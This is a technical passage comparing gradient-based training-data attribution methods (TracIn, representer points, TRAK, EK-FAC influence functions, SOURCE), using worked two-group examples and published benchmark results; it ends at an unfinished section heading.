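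A few parameters with unusually large gradients can have a similar effect. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) therefore rescales each parameter's gradient by an estimate of its typical size, taken from the optimizer.

For models trained with Adam, such a rescaling follows from TracIn's own derivation. Adam divides each parameter's update by √v, where v is a running average of its squared gradients. If we ignore momentum and treat v as fixed, the first-order loss change from one example is

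η ∇L(z)ᵀ D ∇L(zᵢ),

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/√v. The curvature matrix in the template is then D⁻¹, not the identity. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledged that the derivation depends on the optimizer, but they expected the checkpoint formula to keep its form.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give reason to doubt this. They trained models with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and predicted the effect of leaving an example out of a single update. For GPT-2, predictions from a formula derived for plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.432 with the true effects, while predictions from one derived for AdamW reached 0.825. For a small image network, the correlation rose from 0.122 to 0.511. Both formulas contain curvature factors that TracIn lacks, so these figures don't measure TracIn's error, but TracIn also assumes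 plain gradient descent.

Without the inverse, the score also depends on how we write the parameters. We can replace the weight for group B with w² or √v, as in the earlier examples, without changing any prediction. For the negatives, the checkpoint at the optimum then contributes:

| Weight for group B | A, TracIn | B, TracIn | A, influence function | B, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
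| θ₂ | −0.07 | −0.090 | −0.333 | −0.500 |
| w² | −0.07 | −0.791 | −0.333 | −0.500 |
| √v | −0.07 | −0.005 | −0.333 | −0.500 |

Transformers allow similar changes. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplies the query weights of an attention head by c and divides its key weights by c, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The query gradients shrink by a factor of c and the key gradients grow by c. With c = 10, the query weights' contribution to a gradient product would be 100 times smaller and the key weights' contribution 100 times larger.

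Kim studied rankings of attention heads, not training examples, and found that typically only one of the top three heads was still in the top three after such a rescaling. The ambiguity may be milder in practice, since balancing the paired weights of eight public models took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. However, some compression tools rescale weights deliberately.

This dependence is less of a fault if TracIn is only meant to divide the loss changes during training among the training examples. Gradient descent on w takes different steps from gradient descent on θ₂, so those loss changes differ. But it is a fault if the scores are meant to describe the final model, whose predictions are identical in all three rows of the table.

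### Cosine normalization

A common modification divides each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call the resulting version of TracInCP gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

GAS(z, zᵢ) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(∇L(z; θₜ), ∇L(zᵢ; θₜ)).

They introduced it to correct what they call the low-loss penalty. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives a low score to any example the model fits well, even if the fit is good only because many similar examples reinforce one another.

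To demonstrate the problem, they trained networks on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. These networks classified every new zero as an airplane, whereas networks trained without the zeros were wrong about half the time. The 150 zeros were clearly responsible, but the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs. None of influence functions, representer points or the two versions of TracIn consistently placed zeros among the five highest-scoring examples. After normalization they all did, and GAS separated the zeros from the photographs best.

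Dividing by the length of the test gradient also stops early checkpoints from dominating. In the two-group example, it removes the factors 1/2 and 1/22, so both checkpoints count equally even for the test loss.

But normalization also removes useful information. Every positive in the two-group example now scores +0.141 and every negative −0.141, while the true effects range from 0.057 to 0.693 in size. Normalization doesn't replace the missing inverse either, because common directions still dominate and the cosine still changes if we reparameterize the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the first and last layers of a ResNet-9 had 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so they also tested a version that normalizes each layer separately.

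Retraining experiments give some support for using the cosine. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the highest-ranked examples for a test image, retrained, and measured how often the new models misclassified it. Normalized rankings did at least as well as the originals at every removal size. The experiment tests whether a method finds an influential group, but does not test whether it gets the effects of individual examples right.

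### Finding mislabelled examples

Pruthi and colleagues originally tested TracIn by using it to find wrong labels. They changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels to the most plausible wrong class, trained a ResNet-56 on the result, and ranked the training examples by self-influence, which is an example's influence score for its own loss. With last-layer gradients, the first 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points.

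This was an impressive result in 2020, but it says little about influence between examples. TracIn's self-influence is

Σₜ ηₜ ‖∇L(zᵢ; θₜ)‖²,

so the method simply looks for examples with long loss gradients. At the optimum of the two-group example, the squared lengths are 0.49 and 0.81 for the negatives and 0.09 and 0.01 for the positives. No comparison between examples is necessary to find the unusual labels. With cosine normalization the search would fail completely, because every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself, as *dattri* (2024) notes.

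The other methods were also at a disadvantage because they used only the final model, which fit 99.6% of its training labels, including most of the wrong ones. TracInCP could use checkpoints from before the network had memorized the errors. Which errors were found also depended on the checkpoint, with epoch 30 revealing more mislabelled deer and frogs and epoch 150 more mislabelled trucks. Weighting all checkpoints equally worked about as well as weighting them by learning rate, even though the learning rate fell by a factor of 1,000 during training.

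A later comparison on MNIST, which Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce, supports this reading. It measures how well self-influence separates wrong labels from correct ones, with 100 as a perfect score. An influence function scored 98.9 and took 4,900 seconds. TracIn scored 98.7 in 5 seconds with one checkpoint and 99.7 in 42 seconds with ten. The extra checkpoints improved the score, but the inverse Hessian made hardly any difference on this task. Bae, Lin and colleagues caution that it is often unclear how such tasks relate to predicting the results of retraining.

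### Further training as a standard

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no checkpoints and can't repeat its training. For this situation, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi et al., 2024) proposes a different standard, which is to continue training from the final parameters, once with all the data and once without zᵢ, and compare the outputs. Subtracting the outputs of the run with all the data removes the effect of longer training, and averaging over many random data orders removes much of the noise.

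A version of TracIn follows directly from this standard. Let G be the gradient of the total training loss at the final parameters. If further training moves the parameters only a little, we can approximate its result by the change Δ that minimizes

GᵀΔ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²,

which is Δ = −G/λ. Leaving out zᵢ removes ∇L(zᵢ) from G, so the two results differ by ∇L(zᵢ)/λ. The estimated effect on the margin is therefore

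(1/λ) g(z)ᵀ gᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

This is TracIn using only the final checkpoint, with 1/λ in place of the learning rate. Adding the Hessian to the approximation gives the damped influence function.

In the table of further steps, the effect of a negative in group B after one step is 1.29 times that of one in group A, exactly the ratio TracIn gives. After 50 steps the ratio is 1.50, as the influence function predicts. First-order scores should therefore work best at the beginning, and influence functions later.

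Wei and colleagues tested this on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9 and on a sentiment task with BERT. They left out 50 or 100 examples one at a time, averaged over 100 random orders, and measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and actual effects. The first-order scores matched the actual effects well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were steadier, and sometimes improved, but never reached the first-order methods' best values. Wei and colleagues suggest that second-order information helps over longer ranges without making the approximation especially good at any point. They may also not have trained long enough to see influence functions at their best.

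All similarities were much lower for the image and text models than for the small tabular ones. The plain dot product generally did better than the cosine, which has no support in the derivation. This is consistent with Hammoudeh and Lowd's removal tests, because the factor 1 − pᵢ carries information about the effect of one example but can hide a group whose members support one another.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found a much less favourable result for small language models learning arithmetic. They briefly continued training from a checkpoint, then repeated the run with random blocks of text removed. Dot products of gradients from a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero. On the same subsets, MAGIC, which differentiates through every optimizer update, had an LDS between 0.57 and 0.99. The result may differ from that of Wei and colleagues partly because of the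 starting point, since a model still acquiring a skill changes faster than a finished one.

Following every update becomes unreliable over long runs. When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps, the backpropagated gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Clipping kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. TracIn can't overflow this way because it never multiplies the effects of successive steps, but it therefore omits the factors that made the short-run predictions accurate.

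## Representer points: splitting a prediction into last-layer contributions

Representer points divide the trained model's output among the training examples using only the last layer, whereas TracIn divides the change in a test example's loss. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, which is named after the representer theorem of kernel methods. Under that theorem, the function that minimizes a penalized loss is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

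### From a penalty to a sum over examples

The lower layers of a network turn each input into a vector of features, which the last layer multiplies by its weights. If we freeze the lower layers, what remains is a linear classifier. With two classes, its gradient feature gᵢ is the label times the feature vector. Now add a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the summed loss and train the last layer to a minimum. The gradient there is zero:

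λθ* − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) gᵢ = 0, so θ* = (1/λ) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) gᵢ.

The weights are therefore a sum over training examples, and multiplying by the test example's gradient feature splits the margin in the same way:

f(z; θ*) = Σᵢ g(z)ᵀgᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / λ.

Each term is a representer value. Yeh and colleagues write it as αᵢ times the similarity of the two feature vectors. In the notation used here, αᵢ = yᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/λ, which is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the logit, divided by the penalty coefficient. Their formula has 2λn in place of λ because they average the loss and use the penalty λ‖θ‖². They call training examples with positive values excitatory and those with negative values inhibitory.

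In the common template, representer points use last-layer gradients from one refitted checkpoint, the weight 1 − pᵢ and the curvature matrix λI. Wei and colleagues derived a final-checkpoint version of TracIn that has the same form but includes gradients from every layer.

With more than two classes, each training example has a separate α for each class, and the method splits each logit into contributions from the training examples. The margin of a multi-class model is not linear in the last layer's weights, so it can't be split exactly in this way.

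### The two-group example with a penalty

With λ = 1, the weights in the two-group example satisfy

7 − 10p_A = θ₁ and 18 − 20p_B = θ₂,

where p_A and p_B are the predicted probabilities of +1 in the two groups. The solution is θ₁ ≈ 0.583 and θ₂ ≈ 1.538, with probabilities of 0.642 and 0.823. The penalty has reduced the test margin from 3.045 to 2.120.

The exact effects below come from refitting without one example while keeping the penalty. The influence function uses the Hessian of the penalized loss:

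| Example | Representer value | Exact effect | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, label +1 | +0.358 | +0.116 | +0.109 |
| A, label −1 | −0.642 | −0.214 | −0.195 |
| B, label +1 | +0.177 | +0.046 | +0.045 |
| B, label −1 | −0.823 | −0.231 | −0.210 |

The representer values add up to the margin, apart from rounding: 7 × 0.358 − 3 × 0.642 = 0.583 for group A, and 18 × 0.177 − 2 × 0.823 = 1.538 for group B. However, they are 3.0 to 3.8 times as large as the leave-one-out effects. The influence function's values are much closer to these effects, but they add up to only 0.57. Without a penalty, they would add up to zero because the training gradients cancel at the optimum.

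### Why an exact split gives the wrong effects

A representer value is an example's contribution to the current output. Deleting the example removes that contribution, but it also changes the probabilities on the remaining examples, and therefore every other α.

A negative example in group A contributes −0.642 to the margin, so removing it would raise the margin by 0.642 if nothing else changed. But as θ₁ rises, the seven positives fit better and their total contribution falls by 0.333. The two remaining negatives fit worse, and their total contribution falls by 0.095. The exact effect of removing the example is therefore a rise of only 0.642 − 0.333 − 0.095 = 0.214.

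The same calculation in general gives the Newton step. Let δ be the change in the parameters when we remove zᵢ. To first order, each remaining 1 − pⱼ changes by −pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) gⱼᵀδ. Subtracting the old equation for the weights from the new one gives

λδ = −(1 − pᵢ) gᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) gⱼgⱼᵀδ.

If we ignore the sum, δ is −(1 − pᵢ)gᵢ/λ, which gives the representer value. If we keep it and move it to the left, we get

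(H₋ᵢ + λI) δ = −(1 − pᵢ) gᵢ,

where H₋ᵢ is the Hessian of the remaining examples' loss without the penalty. This is the Newton step for the penalized model. The inverse curvature matrix therefore describes how the other examples respond to the removal, and representer points leave that response out.

The omission matters little when λ is much larger than the curvature of the loss, but it matters a lot when many examples share a direction. As in the comparison with TracIn, removing one negative from a thousand copies of group A has almost no effect, yet its representer value is about −0.70. The positives now contribute about +2,101 and the negatives about −2,100, and before rounding these still sum exactly to θ₁ ≈ 0.847.

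A recent study of photographs of gorillas compared the two quantities on real data. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, fitted a linear classifier that predicts a gorilla's sex from the features of an image model. Blackbacks, which are maturing males and hard to tell from adult females, were four times as common among the examples with the largest representer contributions as in the training data. The researchers then removed all images of one gorilla at a time and refitted the classifier. No removal changed its AUROC on new gorillas by more than 0.016. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random male above a random female.)

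The gorillas with the largest contributions also had the largest leave-one-out effects, but removing some of them improved the classifier. The comparison is loose because the leave-one-out effects are on overall accuracy, not on single predictions. It still shows that a large contribution doesn't mean that a gorilla is necessary or even helpful to the classifier.

### Without a penalty

At λ = 0, the formula divides by zero. The stationarity condition becomes Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) gᵢ = 0, which no longer expresses the weights as a sum over examples.

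A small penalty avoids division by zero but gives large contributions that nearly cancel. With λ = 0.01 in the two-group example, the test margin is 3.03, but each negative in group B contributes −89.9 and each positive in group A +30.1. Training also has to be very precise, because if a gradient r remains when it stops, the sum over examples differs from the weights by r/λ. At λ = 0.01, a leftover gradient of 0.01 in group A would cause an error of 1, which is larger than the weight itself. This is why Yeh and colleagues finish training with a line search or with L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses estimates of curvature.

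The existence of an exact split is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many exact splits are possible. In the two-group example, we could credit all of θ₁ to the seven positives in group A, at 0.083 each, and give the negatives nothing. The predictions would be the same for every input. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, describe the general case, in which any change to the coefficients that the matrix of training similarities maps to zero leaves the model unchanged. They use the loss derivative because it measures how sensitive the loss is to each prediction, but other coefficients can give the same predictions.

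### Refitting a trained network

Most trained networks don't satisfy the penalized condition on their last layer, so Yeh and colleagues refit that layer with the penalty, starting from the trained weights. They train it to reproduce the original network's predicted probabilities instead of the labels, to keep the refitted model close to the original.

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the probabilities rebuilt from representer values had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual ones. This is a good check on the refitting, but any of the alternative splits would pass it too.

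Changing the training target also changes the coefficients. The derivative of the loss is now the difference between two probabilities, so with q for the original network's probability of +1 and p for the refitted one,

αᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/λ.

An example's label no longer appears in its contribution. In the two-group example without a penalty, q is 0.7 throughout group A and 0.9 throughout group B. Refitting to these probabilities with λ = 1 gives the same weights as before, 0.583 and 1.538. But every example in group A now contributes +0.058 and every example in group B +0.077, including the negatives. This matters less in a network that fits nearly all its training labels, because q is then close to the label. But a mislabelled example that the network has not fitted counts towards the class the network predicts for it.

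The coefficients now depend on how far the penalty pulls the refitted model from the original, so they should be sensitive to λ. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) found that the three top-ranked training images for one CIFAR-10 test image changed as they varied λ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹ for a ResNet. Pruthi and colleagues also warn that the scores may not be faithful to the original model.

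Sui and colleagues also found that different test images in the same predicted class got nearly identical rankings. If the features of these images all point in roughly the same direction, the ranking depends largely on αᵢ times the training features. An inverse curvature matrix would reduce the weight of this shared direction.

This casts some doubt on the best-known example of the method. Yeh and colleagues examined 12 photographs of antelopes that a network had classified as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. They showed antelopes next to other animals and had labels such as zebra or elephant. The labels are confusing, as Yeh and colleagues conclude, but the same images may recur partly because the ranking hardly depends on the test image.

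Sui and colleagues address both problems by expanding the loss gradient around a point close to the trained weights. The new coefficients explain the original model, need no penalty and contain an inverse Hessian. Each training example's coefficient also includes an equal share of the nearby weights, which accounts for the part of the output that influence scores can't capture. Apart from this share, the result is close to an influence function on the last layer. Their method gave different rankings for different test images and found up to 3% more wrong labels than the original method.

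*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose weights depend only on training examples near or beyond the boundary of their class. All other examples contribute exactly zero, so the explanation is shorter. The explanation still describes a substitute model, though Yolcu and colleagues justify the substitution with theoretical results in which gradient descent approaches a similar solution.

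Speed was the original method's main advantage. On CIFAR-10, Yeh and colleagues needed about 7 seconds for the refit and 0.1 seconds for each test image, compared with 267 seconds per image for influence functions. They also reported that over 30% of test images had influence-function scores of exactly zero. They computed influence on the test loss, whose gradient contains the test example's factor 1 − p and can vanish when the model is confident. Some of the representer method's advantage therefore comes from explaining a logit instead of the loss. Representer values are still used as a baseline for choosing training data, for example in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026).

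### Other kernels and coefficients

Tsai and colleagues generalize the method to any score of the form

score(z, zᵢ) = αᵢ K(zᵢ, z),

where αᵢ depends only on the training example and K is a kernel. They prove that a score has this form exactly when it satisfies five conditions. For instance, an example with no effect on itself must have no effect on any other. Another condition concerns cycles of training examples: multiplying the scores from a to b, b to c and c to a must give the same result as going round the other way.

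These conditions don't favour one method over another. Influence functions satisfy them with K = g(z)ᵀH⁻¹g(zᵢ) if H has only positive eigenvalues. The TRAK score for a single network, before thresholding, also satisfies them. A separate condition, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the output. Representer points meet it for the refitted model, but the two-group example shows that this brings them no closer to leave-one-out effects. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* extends the theorem to penalties other than the ridge penalty.

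For the coefficients, Tsai and colleagues compare three choices:

1. The surrogate derivative comes from refitting a model with the chosen kernel, as in the original method.
2. The target derivative is the loss derivative of the original network, which needs no refitting.
3. The tracking coefficient adds up an example's loss derivatives, multiplied by the learning rate, over all the training steps that used it.

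For a linear model, tracking gives an exact split and needs no penalty term. When gradient descent starts from θ = 0, the weights are the sum of all its updates, so each example contributes the sum of its own updates. The result equals TracIn's margin score summed over every step. For a network, TracIn uses new gradients at each checkpoint, while tracking representers multiply the accumulated coefficient by one fixed kernel. Tracking representers therefore need no stored checkpoints, but like TracIn scores, they keep growing after a model has converged.

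Tsai and colleagues tested the variants by removing up to 10% of the training data, choosing the examples with the most negative scores for a test example, and retraining. The figures show how much the test example's prediction score rose on average, so higher is better. All four tasks have two classes:

| Dataset | Original representer points | Last-layer features, tracking | Full gradients, tracking |
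|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.51 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 3.26 |
| Toxicity (online comments) | 0.37 | 1.34 | 2.08 |
| AGnews (news articles) | 0.86 | 2.14 | 2.56 |

Tracking alone improved the result on every dataset, and on three of the four it helped more than changing the features afterwards. Tsai and colleagues suggest that loss derivatives carry less information once the loss has flattened. With full gradients, refitting did worse than using the original network's derivatives, scoring 1.88 against 2.41 on MNIST and 2.27 against 2.81 on CIFAR-10.

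### Last-layer features against full gradients

Park and colleagues measured how much information the last layer lacks. They ran TRAK with the features that enter the last layer in place of the projected gradients, averaging over 100 networks in each case:

| Dataset | LDS, last-layer features | LDS, full gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.198 | 0.516 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.120 | 0.413 |
| QNLI | 0.195 | 0.589 |

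This experiment tests the last-layer features but not the representer formula. The last-layer version still inverts a matrix and needs neither a penalty nor a refit, so it is nearly the same as a last-layer influence function, which scored about 0.19 on QNLI. Representer points also omit the inverse, which mattered most in the ablation of TRAK, but Park and colleagues did not test omitting the inverse and using only last-layer features together.

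Averaging over networks matters as much for the last-layer version as it does for full gradients. With a single network, the last-layer version had an LDS of only 0.006, but with an ensemble it did better than the other gradient-based methods in the comparison.

Park and colleagues expect the disadvantage of last-layer features to grow on more complex tasks, because they see a larger gap on CIFAR-10 than on the two-class datasets. The CIFAR-10 gap is larger only in relative terms, with the last layer reaching 29% of the full score, compared with 38% on CIFAR-2 and 33% on QNLI. In absolute terms, it is the smallest of the three. Some of the gap may also come from the number of features, since BERT-base has 768 in its last layer, while TRAK normally uses 4,000 projected dimensions on QNLI.

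## The four methods side by side and against retraining

TRAK, EK-FAC influence functions, TracIn and representer points all fit the common template, but each fills in its parts differently. In their original forms, they compare as follows:

| | TRAK | EK-FAC influence functions | TracIn | Representer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Margin | Log-probability of a completion | Test loss | Logit of a refitted model |
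| Gradients | All parameters, randomly projected to k entries | Full length, from the MLP layers of a language model | Full length, or from selected layers | Last layer only |
| Curvature matrix | Gradient Gram matrix, undamped | Damped Gauss–Newton matrix, one Kronecker-factored block per layer | Identity | λI, from the ridge penalty |
| Normalization | None, but small scores become zero | None | None (GAS uses cosines) | None |
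| Checkpoints | The last one from each of several networks, each trained on a random half of the data | The last one from a single run | Several from a single run | One, with a refitted last layer |
| Quantity estimated | Leave-one-out effect averaged over random subsets, up to scale | Effect of removing an example while staying close to the trained model | The example's share of the fall in test loss | The example's share of the logit |

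Most of these choices are independent of one another. One can use TracIn to explain a margin, for example, or average EK-FAC scores over several networks. So when two methods score differently in a test, the curvature matrix is only one possible reason.

In the two-group example, with the test margin as the output, the methods give these scores:

| Removed example | Exact effect | TRAK | EK-FAC | TracIn, two checkpoints | Representer points, λ = 1 |
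|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, label +1 | +0.154 | +0.030 | +0.143 | +0.08 | +0.358 |
| A, label −1 | −0.405 | −0.070 | −0.333 | −0.12 | −0.642 |
| B, label +1 | +0.057 | +0.005 | +0.056 | +0.06 | +0.177 |
| B, label −1 | −0.693 | −0.045 | −0.500 | −0.14 | −0.823 |

The TRAK column uses one network and no projection. The representer values are for a penalized model, whose exact effects are +0.116, −0.214, +0.046 and −0.231.

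Only EK-FAC gets close to the right scale. TRAK is the only method that ranks the two kinds of negative in the wrong order. Within a group, TRAK and EK-FAC agree on relative importance. Both make a negative in group B nine times as important as a positive, because the factor 1 − p is 0.9 for the negative and 0.1 for the positive. The true ratio is about 12. All examples in a group have the same gradient feature apart from its sign, so a different curvature matrix would multiply all their scores by the same number and change only the comparisons between groups.

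### Limits in which the methods coincide

Some of the methods turn into one another when a setting becomes extreme or an assumption holds exactly:

| Start with | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A damped influence function | Make the damping much larger than the curvature | TracIn with one checkpoint |
| TracIn with one checkpoint | Use only a last layer refitted with a ridge penalty, and set the learning rate to 1/λ | Representer points |
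| A Gauss–Newton influence function, split at the margin | Give every training example the same p | TRAK for one network without projection, up to a constant |
| TracIn at every training step | Include the later factors (I − ηH) and take the test gradient at the end | The exact derivative of the training run |

For very large λ, (C + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, whatever C is. The influence function is then close to g(z)ᵀgᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/λ, which is TracIn with 1/λ as the learning rate. In the two-group example, a negative in group B has 1.50 times the score of one in group A without damping, 1.42 times with λ = 1, and 1.29 times with λ = 100, which matches the ratio from TracIn at the optimum. Two curvature matrices therefore give nearly the same scores under very strong damping, so we can learn little about either matrix by comparing them there.

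Representer points reach the same limit, but in that method λ is also a penalty on the weights. With λ = 100, the influence function of the penalized model would be 2.4% smaller than the representer value in group A and 4.8% smaller in group B. But that penalty would also reduce the test margin from 3.045 to about 0.10, leaving a model that has learned almost nothing.

If p is the same for every training example, R can't change the ranking, and K-FAC becomes exact in the two-group example. In trained networks, p usually varies widely between examples.

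### The 2023 comparison

When Park and colleagues introduced TRAK, they compared it with existing methods. On ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10, TRAK had an LDS of 0.271 with 20 networks, compared with 0.056 for TracIn and 0.037 for influence functions. On QNLI, TRAK reached 0.589 with 100 networks, while influence functions reached about 0.19. TRAK also had the best LDS on ImageNet for the amount of computation it used. Datamodels, which fit attribution scores directly to the outputs of retrained networks, could match TRAK's accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 version used up to 300,000 networks.

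These were large improvements at the time, but they don't show whether TRAK is better than EK-FAC, because Grosse and colleagues published their EK-FAC influence functions later that year. The influence functions in the TRAK comparison used only the last layer and solved for the inverse with LiSSA, with 5,000 iterations and a damping of 0.01. When Park and colleagues added more layers, the solver diverged or ran out of memory.

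Using only the last layer could explain much of the low score, since doing the same with TRAK cut its LDS on CIFAR-10 to less than a third of its full value.

The TracIn baseline used the whole network but projected the gradients to between 500 and 1,000 dimensions, while TRAK used 20,000. Both baselines also used gradients of the test loss, although the LDS measured margins. Using the loss multiplies each network's scores by its own value of 1 − p for the test image. When the scores are averaged over networks, a network with p = 0.6 on that image therefore counts 40 times as much as one with p = 0.99, other things being equal.

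The methods also averaged over different numbers of networks, and Park and colleagues chose TRAK's threshold to maximize the LDS. The comparison therefore reflects differences in features, averaging and tuning as well as curvature.

### TRAK and EK-FAC on the same task

Bae, Lin and colleagues compared TRAK with EK-FAC while testing their own method, SOURCE. Their most detailed results are for FashionMNIST, a set of small photographs of clothing. They trained a three-layer MLP on about 10% of the data, or roughly 6,000 images, and computed the LDS from margins after retraining on random halves:

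| Method | Checkpoints per run | LDS, one run | LDS, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 1 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 6 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Hydra | Every step | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SOURCE | 6 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TracIn used full-length gradients here and estimated effects on the margin, so it had neither disadvantage of the 2023 baseline. Bae, Lin and colleagues also estimated each example's effect directly, by comparing the outputs of networks trained with and without it. This reached an LDS of only 0.11 with 512 retrained networks.

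Averaging helped some methods much more than others. To see what this implies, suppose that each run's scores consist of a part that all runs share and independent noise. Averaging over M runs then gives a correlation of about

c / √(1 + v/M),

where c is the correlation with unlimited runs and v is the ratio of noise variance to shared variance. For EK-FAC, the two results imply v ≈ 1.6 and a limit just under 0.5. For TracIn, they imply v ≈ 0.1 and a limit of about 0.21, so nearly all of TracIn's error repeats from run to run.

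TRAK's score improved by a factor of 3.25. In this model, averaging ten runs can improve a correlation by at most √10 ≈ 3.16, and the small excess is within rounding. A single TRAK estimate was therefore almost entirely noise, and more networks would probably have raised the score further. The model fits TRAK less well than the other methods because each of TRAK's ten networks trained on half the data, which may itself raise the LDS.

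The projection size probably added to TRAK's noise. With k = 4,096 and about 6,000 images, the leverages average 0.68, compared with 0.4 in Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. For an unrelated test gradient in the Gaussian model, the expected sum of squared coefficients, k/(n − k − 1), is about 2.2 instead of 0.67. Wang and colleagues found that TRAK worked in a similar situation once they tuned the damping, but here TRAK had no damping and EK-FAC had almost none (10⁻⁸).

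EK-FAC was therefore clearly better on this task than TRAK as normally configured. The result doesn't show how much of that advantage would remain if both methods had tuned damping and many more networks. Testing this would be useful, particularly with R restored in TRAK's matrix.

### Curvature and the training path

SOURCE estimates the factors (I − ηH) from a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments, three in most of these experiments, and treats the Hessian, the gradients and the learning rate as constant within each segment.

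In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps then contributes the example's average loss gradient with the weight

[1 − exp(−ηKσ)] / σ,

and each later segment multiplies that contribution by exp(−ηKσ). Suppose that ηK = 10 in each of three segments. In a direction with σ = 1, the factor is 0.00005, so later training erases everything except the contribution of the last segment. With σ = 0.01, the factor is 0.90, and the first two segments supply 63% of the total weight.

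Comparing Hydra with EK-FAC influence functions and SOURCE helps separate the effects of the training path and curvature. Hydra uses the gradients from every training step but no curvature, and its LDS from a single run was 0.16. EK-FAC influence functions use curvature but only the final gradients, and reached 0.30. SOURCE uses both and reached 0.46. Including the whole training path therefore helped considerably when combined with curvature, but was of little use without it.

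Some of SOURCE's advantage over EK-FAC may come from damping, because SOURCE's weights act like a damping of about 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of training steps. The FashionMNIST networks trained for about 1,900 steps at a learning rate of 0.03, so 1/(ηK) is roughly 0.02, or several times less if we account for momentum. The influence functions used a damping of 10⁻⁸. In every direction with a curvature between these values, the two methods weight the gradients very differently even if the gradients never change. An influence function with damping 1/(ηK) would have been a fairer baseline for measuring the value of earlier checkpoints.

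The ranking of the methods also depends on when training stops. Bae, Lin and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs on data in which they had corrupted 30% of the labels or target values. In this setting, EK-FAC influence functions did worse than TracIn, while SOURCE still did best. We would expect this if the final gradients are a poor guide to a run that ended early.

The methods' ranking can also change with the retraining test. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10. But when Bae, Lin and colleagues retrained without the training images each method ranked highest for a CIFAR-10 test image, removing SOURCE's choices caused the most misclassifications.

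On neural networks, none of the methods predicted the effect of removing a single example well, and their correlations were much lower than for removing larger random sets. The influence formula alone can't explain this, since it predicted the effect of single removals well for linear and logistic regressions solved to the exact optimum. In networks, the effect of one example is small compared with the noise from retraining.

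### Changing only the curvature matrix

The November 2026 study by Sindlinger and colleagues comes closer to isolating curvature in language models. They compared three scores that all use projected gradients from the final checkpoint and normalize them to unit length:

1. GradSim uses the identity, so it is a one-checkpoint version of TracIn with cosines.
2. TrackStar uses an empirical Fisher matrix computed from projected gradients, with some weight on the gradients of the test sentences.
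3. K-FAC approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix and is the closest of the three to EK-FAC influence functions.

The study did not include TRAK. TrackStar is the most similar method in the study, but unlike TRAK it uses loss gradients and a separate matrix for each block of weights.

To test the scores, the researchers removed every sentence their filters flagged as containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test cases that the original model got right and the second model got wrong. Then they ranked the training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct version of a test sentence than the incorrect one. Precision@10 is the share of the top ten sentences that contain the construction or fact.

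The largest model was a GPT-2 medium trained on 5.6 billion tokens, with one random seed. K-FAC was best on all four grammatical constructions, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was always the weakest. Precision was at most 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", 51% for two other constructions, 30% for reflexive pronouns and 35% for facts.

Curvature therefore improved retrieval, although no single matrix was best in every case. K-FAC's advantage on grammar doesn't necessarily extend to predicting the outcome of retraining. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", but retrieving it counts as an error because it has no reflexive pronoun. Conversely, BM25, a simple keyword search, found reflexive pronouns with 100% precision because it only had to match the word.

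How the gradients were compressed mattered more than EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction. In a supplementary test on the grammatical constructions, EK-FAC had an average precision of 56.1% and K-FAC 55.9% when both applied the curvature before projecting the gradients. K-FAC fell to 54.1% with a faster procedure that did both at once. In a smaller check with 16 test pairs per construction, the rankings from EK-FAC and K-FAC had correlations of at least 0.97. But when the researchers kept the training gradients at full length and compressed the test gradients instead, as Grosse and colleagues had done, the rankings' correlations with those from the other versions were only 0.20 to 0.75.

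### Sampling instead of inverting

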